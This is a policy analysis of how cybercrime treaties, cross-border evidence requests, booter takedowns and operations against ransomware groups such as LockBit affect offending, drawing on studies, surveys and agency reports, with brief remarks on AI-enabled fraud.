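The number of countries that have joined a cybercrime treaty is weak evidence of its effect on crime. The best evidence that such a treaty changes what offenders do comes from *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017). The paper studied distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a computer with traffic until it stops working. Its data covered attacks on computers in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. During those years, 23 of the countries were enforcing the Budapest Convention.

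The attacks in the sample used random false return addresses, so the victims' computers sent their replies to addresses all over the internet. Researchers who monitor unused addresses can pick up some of those replies and count the victims without relying on police reports. That is a big advantage, because a country that starts to take cybercrime seriously usually records more of it. The researchers compared the number of victims, relative to the size of each country's internet, before and after enforcement began. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes on particular days, and each country's own trend, wealth, quality of government and domestic cybercrime laws.

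Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent. According to a summary by HKUST (2017), Hui's university in Hong Kong, the reduction reached 68.7 percent in countries that enforced it without reservations. Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, and those with reservations on international cooperation saw no similar benefit. Attacks were more common where a country had limited its duty to preserve stored data for other states.

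Some of the attacks moved to countries that did not enforce the convention, and the gap between those countries and the enforcing ones widened over time. This displacement inflates the measured difference. If an attacker drops a target in France and picks one in a country outside the treaty, the move is counted twice, as one attack fewer in the first country and one more in the second. But when Hui and colleagues looked only at the 23 enforcing countries, which began enforcement at different times, they still found a reduction of about 16 percent, so displacement can't explain the whole result. The benefit to the world as a whole was probably smaller than the headline figure, and the researchers considered the effect of piecemeal enforcement "ambiguous at best".

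Reductions appeared only from 2006. In 2004, enforcing countries had about 28 percent more attacks than the model would otherwise predict, and in 2005 there was no clear difference. Measured from the date each country started enforcing, the reduction grew from roughly 19 percent in the first year to 67 percent in the fourth, though only countries that started by 2005 could have had a fourth year in the data. The delay is consistent with a treaty that works through training and working relationships, but it could also reflect some other improvement in the early joiners that the researchers could not measure.

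The researchers collected posts from hacker forums, and some show users thinking about borders. One user advised using a relay in a different country because its operator would not have to hand over records. Another explained dual criminality correctly, using the Philippine worm as his example. Others were confidently wrong, and several told worried beginners that the police could do nothing about an attack overseas. The posts are weak evidence of what caused the fall, because the researchers chose them to illustrate their argument and most date from after 2008.

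*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim 2009), an earlier paper by two of the three authors, points the same way. It examined attacks coming from 62 countries, rather than attacks on them, and estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks from a country by 16 to 25 percent.

All of this evidence concerns DDoS attacks from nearly twenty years ago. A DDoS attacker who wants to extort someone can easily switch to a target in another country, while a romance scammer is more tied to victims whose language he or his chatbot can use. The finding about preserved data is probably the most useful for AI misuse because it suggests that offenders worry about records that foreign police can obtain, although no provider holds such records when an offender uses a downloaded model.

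### Passing a law is the easy part

By the end of 2025, 134 states, or 69 percent of UN members, had laws covering most of the offences in the Budapest Convention, up from 70 in 2013. Only 104 had most of its investigative powers. These figures come from the Council of Europe, which calls its survey cursory and says it is sometimes hard to tell from outside which powers the police have. The gap is widest in Asia, where 21 of 42 states had the offences but only 12 had the powers. If a country has only the offences, hacking is illegal but the police may have no quick way to stop a company from deleting the evidence. Many such countries rely on general search and seizure rules.

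Nearly every state has started to reform its cybercrime laws, but some drafts sit in parliament for years or never pass. Some governments hold back from passing a new law because they lack the staff to apply it. Others pass one but never issue the regulations needed to use it.

Hui and colleagues' data also suggest that national laws alone are not enough. Of their 106 countries, 46 introduced cybercrime laws without ratifying the convention. In most of the statistical tests, more domestic laws were associated with fewer attacks. But the convention's effect was stronger in countries whose networks had more connections to countries enforcing it, and weaker in those more connected to countries that had only their own laws. An attacker can route traffic through a country that has a cybercrime law but nobody available to answer a foreign request.

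Cost is another obstacle. One forum user pointed out that pursuing a crime in another country costs tens of thousands of dollars, so nobody will do it for a few hundred stolen from a foreign bank account. The state that holds the suspect or the evidence pays for much of the work, while the victims who benefit live elsewhere.

Governments seem to be using the convention more. The Council of Europe records that in December 2024 the committee of the convention's members noted a "considerable increase" in the use of its tools, though this relies on members' own reports and does not count convictions. Even a very large case can take years. Peters and Jordan (2019), in *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap*, describe a ring that began targeting banks in 2013 and hit more than 100 financial institutions in over 40 countries, causing more than €1 billion in losses. In March 2018, Europol announced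 the arrest of the ring's suspected leader.

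## How long does it take to get evidence from another country?

A formal request for evidence from another country takes about ten months on average, and many computer records disappear sooner. The newest of several government attempts to shorten the wait is an EU law that has applied since 18 August 2026. It gives companies ten days to answer an order from another member state, but so far only some member states can use it.

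### The route of a request

In the fraud case, a prosecutor in state C, where the victims live, wants to know who opened the ring's account with the AI company in state D. The prosecutor writes an MLA request that sets out the facts, the suspected crime, the records C needs and the reasons for thinking the company has them. After translation, the request goes to C's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, which checks it and sends it to D's central authority.

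Officials in D then check the request against the treaty and their own law. If something is missing, they send questions back along the same route. Otherwise they pass the request to a local prosecutor, who may have to persuade a judge to issue a production order. The judge applies D's legal standards. In the United States, for example, investigators must show probable cause to obtain the content of private messages, and some European prosecutors find it hard to write requests that meet this standard. Once the company receives the order, it searches its records and hands them over, and the evidence is sent back through both central authorities.

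The company's search is only one step, and a request can wait in a queue at each of the others. The Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the members of the Budapest Convention, found in its *T-CY assessment report* (2014) that an answer normally took six to 24 months, based on replies from 42 states. Most of the states could not say how many requests they handled. Investigators often dropped cases or avoided MLA altogether. Police forces shared information directly with each other 10 to 50 times as often as states used MLA, but prosecutors often could not use that information in court.

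Some of the Cybercrime Convention Committee's recommendations show how basic the problems were. According to its *Assessment report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2017), the committee had urged states to send requests electronically, use fewer steps, assign more staff who understood technology, and confirm receipt of requests.

EU countries have a faster procedure among themselves, the European Investigation Order (EIO), in which a judge or prosecutor in one country asks an authority in another to gather evidence. The European Commission's *E-evidence* gives an average of ten months for mutual legal assistance (MLA) and up to 120 days for an EIO. The new European Production Order goes directly to the company that holds the data, or to its representative, and requires an answer within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

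These figures are not strictly comparable, because ten months is an average and the others are legal deadlines, which can be missed. In a survey for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), a quarter of EU judicial authorities named missed EIO deadlines as one of their main problems. Almost three-quarters named slow MLA with countries outside the EU, so the 2014 complaint is still current.

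### Freezing the records first

The oldest shortcut tries to keep evidence from being lost during MLA, though it doesn't make MLA faster. An investigator in C can call D's 24-hour contact point and ask to have the company's records preserved. The Budapest Convention requires D to keep them for at least 60 days, which gives C time to send the full request. Once that request arrives, the records must be kept until D decides on it.

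The committee's 2017 report called preservation "the most basic, frequently-used and least-intrusive" of the convention's tools. Most states that replied said they could do it. But Hungary, Mauritius and Turkey either required a full MLA request before preserving anything or fell short of the convention in some other way. Requiring an MLA request first defeats the purpose of preservation, because the records can disappear while officials process the request.

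The new EU law has its own preservation order, which goes directly to the company's representative. It lasts up to 60 days, and investigators can extend it to 90, according to Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026).

### Asking the company directly

Police can also skip the foreign authorities and ask the company to hand over records voluntarily. In the SIRIUS survey, 57 percent of EU police respondents said they used this kind of request most in 2024, compared with 14 percent for MLA. Companies usually limit voluntary help to non-content data, such as the name on an account, a telephone number or a log of connections, and don't hand over the messages themselves.

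SIRIUS is a joint project of Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Between August and November 2025, Europol collected 227 survey responses from police, 197 of them from the EU. Eurojust received 63 responses from judges and prosecutors in all 27 member states and 22 from other countries. Staff also interviewed 12 companies and an industry association. The responses were voluntary and few, so the percentages are a rough guide to practitioners' experience.

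The counts of requests come from a different source, the transparency reports of Airbnb, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and Yahoo. EU authorities sent these companies 303,289 requests in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018. Google and Meta received 82 percent of them. Authorities obtained data in 76 percent of cases, up from 58 percent in 2018. Emergency requests, mostly about imminent danger to a person, rose by 32 percent in a year to 28,608, and French authorities sent two-thirds of those.

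The 76 percent success rate, impressive for a system that relies on goodwill, mainly reflects how well police deal with two very large companies that they contact all the time. The rate was 83 percent for Google and only 10 percent for Reddit. Google and Meta count a request as successful if they produced any data, so investigators may not have received everything they asked for. The sample includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. AI platforms are only starting to matter to these officers, 8 percent of whom listed them among the most relevant services for investigations in 2024, compared with none the year before.

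Only 14 EU states clearly allow their authorities to gather evidence through voluntary disclosure. Four forbid it, and in the other nine the law doesn't address it. Judges and prosecutors complained most often that they couldn't work out how and where to send a request. This is probably even harder when the company is small or new.

### Agreements to bypass the second state

US law generally forbids communications providers in the United States from giving the content of messages directly to foreign governments. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the US government to lift this ban for countries with which it has made an agreement. Investigators in those countries can then, under their own country's law, send orders for evidence of serious crime directly to American companies. An agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024.

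The EU has no such agreement. According to the Council of the EU's *Better access to e-evidence to fight crime*, negotiations began in September 2019 and are ongoing. In the meantime, European investigators who want data from a company in the United States depend on voluntary help or MLA.

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol would give more countries a similar but narrower route. Investigators could order a provider in another member state to reveal who holds an account, and could ask a domain registrar who registered a website. Governments could also more quickly exchange traffic data, which shows who communicated with whom and when. In emergencies, they would have a faster procedure for obtaining other evidence. For companies, the protocol sets no deadlines or penalties as strong as those in the new EU law.

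None of this is available yet. The protocol opened for signature in May 2022, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories. Four have ratified it, most recently Hungary in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April. Eurojust's president wrote in the SIRIUS report that prosecutors looked forward to the protocol's introduction in August 2026, but it has not entered into force.

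### The EU's ten-day order

The e-Evidence Regulation is the most ambitious of the shortcuts because companies must comply. A company that offers communications or certain other online services in the EU has to name an office or legal representative there to receive orders, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. A judicial authority in one member state can then order that office or representative to produce records. Fines for violations can reach 2 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

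The Regulation applies in every member state except Denmark, but it depends on a companion directive that each state must write into national law. The deadline was 18 February 2026, and most states missed it. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching*, written by a lawyer at Bird & Bird shortly before the August start date, counted eleven states with the necessary laws and ten with no visible progress. The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026) reports that Portugal published its law on 20 August and gave companies six months to appoint a representative. The Netherlands does not expect its law to take effect until early 2027.

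A missing law in either country can block an order. Morgan, Guard and Rexin explain in *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?* that authorities can only address an order to a representative in a country that has passed its law. The Commission also considers it risky for authorities to issue orders before their own government has told the Commission which authorities are competent. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* in late September that French magistrates, who could not use the new procedure although a German judge could, were publicly pressing their government to act.

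Ireland has passed its law, which probably matters more than any other country's progress. Irish authorities expect many large service providers to name a representative there. Ireland has also never taken part in the European Investigation Order, so until August other EU countries had to use mutual legal assistance, which is slow, to compel a company in Ireland to produce records.

The computer system for sending orders was late as well. On the day the Regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) described the system as not yet operational and concluded that authorities could not formally submit orders. Conventus Law instead reads the rules as allowing authorities to send orders by other suitable means, with the deadlines still applying. Authorities seem to have followed the second reading. They had begun issuing requests by 25 September, according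 to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), though Morgan and colleagues refer only to indications that orders have gone out. The ten-day figure is therefore still a legal deadline rather than a measured response time.

Even when the system works, it limits each transmission to 25 megabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August*. That is more than enough for account details but far too small for a copy of a server.

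The new law could also weaken the voluntary system that police use most. SIRIUS staff asked companies whether they would keep answering voluntary requests. Some planned to run both systems, some had not decided and some intended to stop. A Danish officer worried that companies would give voluntary requests lower priority, which would hurt Denmark because it is outside the Regulation. If companies stop helping voluntarily before the remaining member states have passed their laws, some investigators will have fewer options than before August.

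### When the records are already gone

In the SIRIUS survey, 41 percent of EU judicial authorities said that, at least once, data they wanted from a company abroad had disappeared by the time they submitted a request. Another 43 percent had made no such requests in 2024, so the share among those that had was about 72 percent. Most of the authorities affected said the missing data had delayed or complicated a case, and about a third said it had significantly affected the outcome.

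Companies keep records for as long as they need them for billing, security or legal reasons, and then many delete them. An EU law required telephone and internet companies to retain certain data for the police, but the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014. Member states now have different rules, or none. In April 2024 the court accepted that a state may require internet access providers to keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to fight crime. The state must ensure that nobody can use the addresses to build a detailed picture of people's private lives, for example by strictly separating them from other data. The European Commission is assessing whether to propose common retention rules.

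None of the shortcuts can recover a log that the company has erased or never created. An investigator also can't ask for records to be preserved until the victim has reported the crime and someone has worked out which company holds them. This delay is especially bad in romance and investment scams, where a victim may believe in the investment for months.

A law requiring companies to keep more data would help, but they would have to store records about millions of innocent people to have evidence against a few criminals. Those records could also leak or be used for other purposes. Faster requests avoid most of these problems, so they are the better first step where records normally survive for a few weeks. They don't help if the company keeps no logs, or if the offender runs a downloaded model and no AI company has logs of its use.

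### The fraud ring, with dates

Suppose that on 8 March 2027 investigators in state C identify the account the ring used with the AI company in D. The account records will show which internet addresses the ring connected from, and these will lead to the rented servers in B. C therefore needs two answers, first from the AI company and then from the hosting firm. The table shows the timing if C takes a week to study the first answer, each MLA request takes the average ten months, and everyone using the EU procedures answers on the last permitted day.

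| Route | Answer from the AI company in D | Request to the hosting firm in B | Answer from the hosting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | 8 January 2028 | 15 January 2028 | 15 November 2028 |
| European Investigation Order | 6 July 2027 | 13 July 2027 | 10 November 2027 |
| European Production Order | 18 March 2027 | 25 March 2027 | 4 April 2027 |

The production order saves about nineteen months and may also keep the evidence from being deleted. C can have the AI company's records preserved on the first day, but it cannot do the same in B because it doesn't yet know that the servers are there. If the hosting firm deletes its connection logs after 90 days, the logs from early March will be gone by early June, and only the production order reaches the firm before then. With more companies in the chain, each wait gives the next company longer to delete its records.

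This is close to the best case for the production order. It requires B, C and D all to be EU states with their laws in place, and the Regulation to cover the AI company. The eight-hour deadline would not normally help, since it is meant for emergencies such as a threat to someone's life, not for lost savings.

If the AI company is American, C can send the order to the company's representative in the EU and may get the account details within ten days. The conversations are harder to get. If the company's lawyers conclude that American law forbids disclosing them, the company can object, and a court then has to consider the conflict. C might end up using MLA to get the conversations, which are the best evidence of the deception. An EU–US agreement could remove this obstacle.

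### What the second state's review is worth

MLA is slow partly because officials in the second state, and often a judge, review the request before any data leave the country. This review adds little in the fraud case, but it can be the only protection for a journalist or an exile whose own government made the request.

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a second state can still block some orders. When the issuing authority wants traffic data or the content of messages, it must as a rule notify the state where the company's representative is, and that state can stop the disclosure on four grounds. The authority doesn't have to notify that state if it only wants to identify the person behind an account. The company can object in a few situations, such as a conflict with foreign law or press freedom, but not on the ground that the investigation is unjustified. It also has little reason to contest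 an order on a customer's behalf, because refusing could lead to a large fine.

European lawmakers treated a person's identity as less sensitive than their messages. This makes sense for most cases, including the fraud ring, where the name behind the account is only a first lead. It makes less sense for an anonymous critic of a government, whose messages may already be public and whose name is what the government wants. Hungary and Costa Rica have kept more control under the Second Additional Protocol. According to their declarations in Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, foreign investigators who send a company an order for account details must notify prosecutors in the company's country at the same time. Those prosecutors can then intervene, but the order doesn't have to wait in a queue first.

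This kind of notification seems better than either full MLA or no review, provided the second state has enough staff to read what it receives. Authorities sent more than 300,000 requests to just eight companies in 2024. If even a small fraction become formal orders to representatives in Ireland, Irish officials will have very little time for each one. Houthoff also warned that the receiving authorities could not review orders without a working computer system, so some of the first orders may have had less scrutiny than the law requires.

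Giving up review is easiest to accept between countries whose courts would nearly always approve each other's requests anyway. EU members share a court and a charter of rights, and people whose data the police obtain can challenge the order. Offering the same ten-day procedure to all 96 signatories of the UN Convention would be reckless, because some of them jail their critics. So fast access to evidence will probably remain limited to small groups of countries that trust each other, and many scam centres and hackers operate from outside those groups.

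## Do takedowns of criminal services last?

When police can't arrest an offender abroad, they can often still shut down the website or servers the offender needs. The effect usually lasts for weeks. In December 2022 police seized dozens of booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for a few dollars. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent and recovered within about six weeks. The effects of takedowns have lasted longer when police removed something offenders found hard to replace, such as their main marketplace.

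### How police prepare an action day

Investigators first identify which servers the service uses, which domain names lead to them, who rents them out and which country each server is in. Academics helped with this for the booter seizures. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*) checked the active booters every week, tested whether they worked and ranked the largest by daily attacks. Police made test purchases to confirm that the sites sold attacks.

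The police then need legal authority in every country where they want to seize something. This was fairly simple for the booters, because 43 of the 49 domain names were registered in the United States, 40 of them with one company, Namecheap. Namecheap, Cloudflare and other American companies helped redirect visitors from the seized domains to a police notice. The FBI left out one booter because its hosting and domains were outside the United States.

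Malware networks are usually spread across several countries. Operation Endgame is a series of international actions, begun in 2024, against malware that gives criminals their first access to a victim's computer. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes how the agency brought prosecutors and police together before an action week in June 2026 and ran a channel for legal questions during it. Europol passed information between police forces and checked who was behind the malware, what equipment they used and where their money went. The authorities act within the same few days because an operator who loses a server in one country can quickly move the others.

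### Why police go after shared infrastructure

*Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reports that about fifty booters are active at any time, but only the ten largest carry out many attacks. Most smaller booters resell attack capacity bought from the larger ones. One operator told the researchers that 70 percent of his capacity came from other sites. If police take down a large booter, its resellers may have nothing left to sell. An AI wrapper service that resells a hosted model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

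The market also depends on a few server managers, who do tedious work that earns them little respect from other hackers. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, several server managers quit. One of them told the researchers that the work was no longer worth the risk. An FBI agent said the operation was aimed mainly at people like them, since the equipment is easy to replace.

Arresting individuals had much less effect. Collier and colleagues counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of those campaigns accounted for 38 of the arrests and had no measurable effect on attacks. Customers moved to another seller, and booter operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe.

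*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured attacks worldwide between June 2016 and April 2019 and found five unusual falls that coincided with action by police, courts or a forum's administrator.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
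| Takedown of Webstresser, a leading booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing and arrests linked to the Mirai botnet (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 booter domains (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers first found periods when attacks fell below the expected level and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. The largest fall followed a court case, although court cases had no consistent effect. In their later paper, Collier and colleagues suggest that some falls after sentencing had other causes, such as large booters closing temporarily. The link between enforcement and the fall in attacks is more convincing for the Webstresser and FBI takedowns, because the researchers saw an unusual number of booters disappear at the same time.

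The Webstresser takedown also provoked retaliation. Dutch police had led the operation, and attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks.

### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains. These belonged to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

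Vu and colleagues could measure the results unusually well because visitors to the seized domains landed on a page that the researchers hosted, where they recorded 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. They used estimates from Similarweb, a web-analytics company, for visits to the booters before the seizures and to their replacement sites. They also read 1,704 forum posts and more than 34,000 messages in booters' Telegram channels.

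The attack counts came from four sources. Two were networks of honeypots, computers that pose as the badly configured machines that booters exploit. In a common type of attack, the booter sends such a machine a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. These attacks use UDP, a basic internet protocol. The third source was NETSCOUT, a security company that collects attack alerts from its customers. The fourth was the running total of attacks that many booters display on their websites to impress buyers.

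#### Quick returns with few customers

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most of their new domains closely resembled the old ones, for example with a different ending in place of .com or .net. All 11 booters seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The sites returned quickly but lost most of their customers, and the replacements received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals had. A new domain is cheap, but customers have to find it, and three-quarters of the internet addresses that reached the seized domains visited only one of them. A popular directory of booters also shut down after the December seizures. Some customers didn't notice the seizures, and their software kept sending attack orders to the seized sites for months.

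#### Six weeks of fewer attacks

All four sources recorded fewer attacks after December. The right-hand column of the table shows the results of Vu and colleagues' statistical model, converted to percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The model allows for the season and the existing trend.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
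| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% (4–26%) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

Attacks fairly clearly fell, but it is much less clear by how much. NETSCOUT's data show no significant change in the types of attack less associated with booters, which is what one would expect if the seizures caused the fall.

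The effect of these takedowns is hard to measure because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Police like to act just before the holidays, when they expect bored teenagers to attack each other's games. In December 2021, when there was no takedown, the same model shows a fall of 37 percent in the Cambridge data and 18 percent in NETSCOUT's UDP data, close to the figures for 2022. The other two sources showed no significant fall in 2021, so the 2022 seizures probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit on that effect.

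By February 2023 attacks were back to their earlier level, and in the Cambridge data they rose above it. Yet the seized booters never got their customers back. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures, and small new ones opened. Customers may have moved to these booters or learned other ways to attack. The seizures did lasting damage to many individual businesses but much less to the trade as a whole.

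In 2018, customers had plenty of alternatives to the 15 booter domains that the FBI seized. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found 58 booter domains by searching for typical words in website names. One large booter that the FBI had not touched gained the most from the operation and ended up with more than 60 percent of reported attacks. After the December 2022 seizures, by contrast, no single booter took over the customers of the seized ones.

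#### Why the May seizures did so little

None of the four sources showed a significant fall after the May 2023 operation, which was smaller than December's. Most of its targets had already been hit in December, and the operators who were easiest to discourage had quit. Those who remained had practice at recovering, and the nine booters hit both times typically had a new site working an hour after registering its domain. Some had also moved away from American companies such as Namecheap, which had registered 82 percent of the domains seized in December but only 54 percent of those seized in May.

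There was also less business to disrupt, because the replacement sites had few visitors. And the May takedown didn't coincide with a Christmas lull, which would have made it look more effective.

Some booters have lasted much longer. The US Justice Department seized one of NightmareStresser's domains in 2022, but the site stayed in business and advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. In September 2026 the department seized NightmareStresser, which had more than 550,000 users, as Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

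### Advertisements, fake sites and warnings

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a cheaper method from December 2017 to June 2018. It bought Google advertisements that told people in the UK searching for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. The advertisements targeted users aged 16 to 24 and cost only a few thousand pounds. They were unlikely to reach regular customers, who already knew where to find booters, but they could discourage newcomers.

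During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The comparison is reasonable because gamers in the two countries share a language and many online communities. Most booter customers also seem to attack people in their own country, so advertising in Britain should mainly protect British targets. Attacks on British targets began growing again in August 2018, about two months after the campaign ended.

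Later advertising campaigns were less encouraging. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) examined seven campaigns in the Netherlands, Portugal and four Nordic countries in 2021 and 2022. It compared attacks on these countries with attacks on six similar countries without campaigns, such as Belgium and Germany. The results were mixed, and it concluded that the advertisements were not clearly effective in the short term.

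That doesn't prove that the British campaign failed too. Google stopped the Norwegian advertisements early because it thought they broke its rules, and the international campaign dealt with hacking as well as DDoS attacks. At one booter, only 48 percent of attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country, so even a perfect national campaign would not have stopped the rest. But the British result comes from one campaign in one country, and better-controlled research has not reproduced it. The method is still worth testing because it costs little.

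The National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters. People who registered received no attack tools, and investigators collected their details, according to the agency's *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023). Officers planned to contact users in the UK and pass foreign users' details to police abroad. The agency announced the operation in March 2023 but refused to reveal how many fake sites it had, so that customers would wonder whether the next booter was real.

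The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the December seizures, but traffic peaked quickly and soon almost disappeared. On HackForums, some users warned each other that the sites were a trap. Vu and colleagues also found more fear of arrest on the forum than five years earlier, and far fewer claims that booters were legal. These changes are encouraging, but there were few relevant posts, and other police operations may have contributed.

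The National Crime Agency later used a similar trick on a real booter, digitalstress.su. It directed users to a copy of the site, took over the service and warned users that the police had their data. Personal warnings can work on sellers too. One former booter operator told Collier and colleagues that he quit after American police emailed him. He thought young people in particular would treat such a message as a second chance.

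An undercover police site that carried out real attacks would harm victims and could encourage people to commit crimes they would not otherwise have committed. The NCA avoided most of this problem by not carrying out any attacks.

### Botnets and dark markets

A successful botnet takedown can leave many machines infected. Defenders may take over the addresses that infected computers contact for instructions, a technique called sinkholing. The operator loses control, but the malware stays on the machines until someone removes it. Vu and colleagues note that millions of computers were still infected years after defenders sinkholed Conficker, one of the largest botnets, despite a major effort to clean them. Many routers were also still infected two years after the authorities disrupted the VPNFilter botnet.

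Operation Endgame has tried to deal with this by hitting several parts of the criminal supply chain at once. Its official website compares that chain to an assembly line, in which one program, Amadey, gets into a computer and another, StealC, then steals its passwords. The June 2026 action targeted both, along with SocGholish, a program that spreads through fake browser updates. According to Eurojust, the authorities disabled 326 servers and 142 domains and recovered 27 million sets of stolen data.

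Five months later, police took down another 102 StealC servers in an action announced on 12 November, according to Otto (2026) in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Either the operators had rebuilt their network or the June action had missed much of it. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that another program, DanaBot, resurfaced after an earlier phase of Operation Endgame.

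The November action covered nine countries and 235 servers in total. It also hit CastleRAT, which gives attackers remote control of a computer, and Gootloader, which spreads through fake legal documents on hacked websites. The US Justice Department said Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. The authorities seized Gootloader's domains and cleaned 681 infected websites. Its operators can buy new domains, but they would have to break into those websites again to use them.

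Officials mostly describe Endgame by what they seized, which shows the size of the operation but not how much crime it prevented. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* reports that the November 2025 phase took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers, over four times as many as the phase a year later. That doesn't make it four times as useful, because one server may control an entire botnet while another only passes on traffic. A better measure would compare new infections by the targeted malware in the following months with infections by malware that the police left alone.

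Some of the benefit remains even if StealC returns. The November 2026 action uncovered stolen login details belonging to 6.4 million victims, and services such as Have I Been Pwned will let people check whether theirs are among them. Victims who change their passwords make the stolen ones useless.

Police have also used displacement to their advantage. When they seized the dark market AlphaBay in 2017, many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were monitoring its server and could collect evidence about them. This tactic depends on police controlling the alternative before they close the original.

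The deterrent effect of such operations is less certain. Vu and colleagues cite research on cybercrime forums that found only minor effects on users. Some gave up, but others said they had moved to another site or changed how they worked.

### What makes an effect last

Domains and servers are the easiest parts of a criminal service to replace. An operator can buy a new domain in minutes and tell customers about it on Telegram. Customers' trust takes longer to rebuild, as the operators of the returning booters found.

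A shared meeting place is harder still to replace. HackForums closed its booter section in 2016, without any seizure, after American law enforcement warned its administrator of legal consequences. The measured fall in attacks lasted only 13 weeks, but nobody had built a comparable marketplace by the time Collier and colleagues published their paper in 2021. Booter sellers had only small, separate channels on Discord and Telegram, where they had to work harder to find customers.

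Despite these lasting changes, total attacks grew again, because removing sellers leaves demand that new sellers can meet. The NCA has since tried to make it harder for new customers to find a seller. Between April and August 2024, it sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from search results, and the sites have almost disappeared from search engines.

An AI wrapper service also needs customers who can find and trust it. Taking down its website could therefore hurt its owner badly, even if the owner still has a copy of the open-weight model and can be back online the next day. A takedown would not affect people who run the model on their own computers.

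Vu and colleagues don't expect repeated takedowns to stop committed booter operators. They think the police can make booters less reliable and harder to find, until only skilled people can carry out DDoS attacks. The May 2023 seizures show the risk of going back to the same sites after a few months, when the police mostly meet operators who have already learned how to recover.

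## Did the operations against ransomware groups reduce the harm?

Police operations have badly damaged several ransomware groups, and ransom payments worldwide fell by more than a quarter in 2024. But criminals claimed to have hit about 50 percent more victims in 2025 than in 2024, so whether the harm fell depends partly on whether one counts payments or victims.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a leak site, a website that lists their victims.

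### Why police attacked trust

In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group writes the software and runs the leak site and the portal where victims negotiate. It rents these to affiliates, the hackers who break into companies, and the two sides share the ransom. LockBit was the largest such business. According to the NCA's *Operation Cronos*, it had 194 affiliates and was responsible for a quarter of ransomware attacks in the year before the police acted against it. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) puts its total at more than 2,500 victims and $500 million in ransoms.

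An affiliate has to trust the core group to hand over his share and keep his identity secret. Some core groups have broken this trust with exit scams, in which they pretend that the police have arrested them and keep the affiliates' money. Victims have to trust the criminals too, because there is little point in paying if the key doesn't work or the stolen data leak anyway. Police can damage both kinds of trust without arresting anyone, which is useful when a group's leaders are out of reach.

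### LockBit's fall and partial return

The NCA, the FBI and police from other countries secretly got into LockBit's systems and copied its data. On 19 February 2024, they then took down its leak site and negotiation portal. The NCA also seized the control panel that affiliates used to prepare attacks, along with LockBit's source code and 1,000 decryption keys for victims.

The NCA then kept the leak site running for several days and published new material about LockBit on it every day, including a list of the affiliates and evidence that LockBit had broken its promises to protect their anonymity and delete stolen data. It shut the site down at the end of the week.

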